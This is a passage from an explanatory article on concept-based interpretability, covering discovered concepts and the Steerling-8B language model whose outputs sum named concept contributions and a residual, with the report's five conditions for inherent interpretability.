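Discovered concepts help more with missing labels than the other substitutes do, because nobody has to know the concepts beforehand. If a network could predict future knee pain from a sign that radiologists had never noticed, an autoencoder might isolate that sign as a feature, and a radiologist could study the X-rays that activate the feature most. Naming the sign would be harder, since there might be no word for it.

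Replacing human labels with machine labels or discovered concepts doesn't make the model more robust. Stammer and colleagues acknowledge that if the teacher relies on a shortcut, the bottleneck will reproduce it. But the shortcut may be easier to spot than with a hand-made list of concepts. If the teacher classifies birds by the water behind them, the bottleneck may contain a concept named "water" instead of a misleading "yellow beak", and a user can then delete it.

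Discovered concepts also do not explain how the network extracts its features. The autoencoder splits up features the network has already computed and does not change how the network computes them from pixels. Instead of human labels, the method relies on the assumption that each entry has one meaning and that its name describes it.

### A language model trained on 33,000 concepts

All these designs classify things, mostly pictures, into a fixed set of classes. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger model from the company Guide Labs, Steerling-8B, which generates text by filling in masked words in blocks. Guide Labs trained it on 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), then on another 150 billion with more code and mathematics.

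The concept labels come from other models. Madsen and colleagues split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had a language model, Mistral Small 3.1, tag each one. A passage about fishing in a Pokémon cartoon received tags such as "storytelling", "lighthearted" and "lure-use". They grouped and filtered the resulting tags, about 500 million in total, into more than 33,000 concepts, then trained an annotator to label the rest of the training text.

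A language model checked the labels by rating how relevant each was to its passage on a scale from 1 to 5, and people rated a smaller sample. Human ratings were about 0.4 points higher. But a score of 2, meaning the concept was at least minimally present, counted as a success, which is a lenient standard for labels meant to define concepts.

The labels enter training through extra terms in the loss:

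L = L_task + Σⱼ λⱼ L_interp,j

Some of these terms match the concept values to the labels. Others discourage the model from relying on a residual, a part of its internal state that no named concept covers. Just before the output, the model's score for each possible word y is a sum:

ℓ_y = Σ_c φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

Here φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c and ρ(y) is the contribution of the residual. If "sports" contributes 1.5, "formal tone" 0.5 and the residual 2.0, the score is 4.0, and removing "sports" lowers it to exactly 2.5.

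Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10 percent of the average benchmark results of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In a series of smaller models spanning a thousandfold range of computing power, the concept layer reduced performance by a small amount that did not grow with scale. The larger models in the series also predicted concepts more accurately and relied less on the residual. These results are encouraging, but they come from the developers' own tests and metrics.

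The report sets out five conditions for calling a model inherently interpretable:

- The concepts are part of the computation that produces the output.
- Their stated contributions correctly predict what happens when someone changes them.
- The changes are of a kind the model met in training.
- The descriptions of the concepts are accurate.
- The concepts account for a large enough share of the prediction.

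The design guarantees the first two for concepts because the score is a plain sum, which would be exact even if the residual contributed 90 percent of the score. Training on masked text supports the third for removing words from the input, since the model has learned to handle gaps. The last two depend on how well training went, so someone has to measure them.

Madsen and colleagues write that the guarantees cover specific questions about the output and don't make the whole model understandable. They also give an example of leakage in which the concept "sports" carries hidden information about gender. Its contribution to the output would still be exactly right, but its name would describe only part of the information it carries.

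Steerling-8B therefore greatly reduces the shortage of labels, if a language model's tags mean what a reader would take them to mean. It does little about the other two claims. A large neural network still turns the text into concept values, and none of the five conditions limits how much those values can change when someone rewords a sentence.
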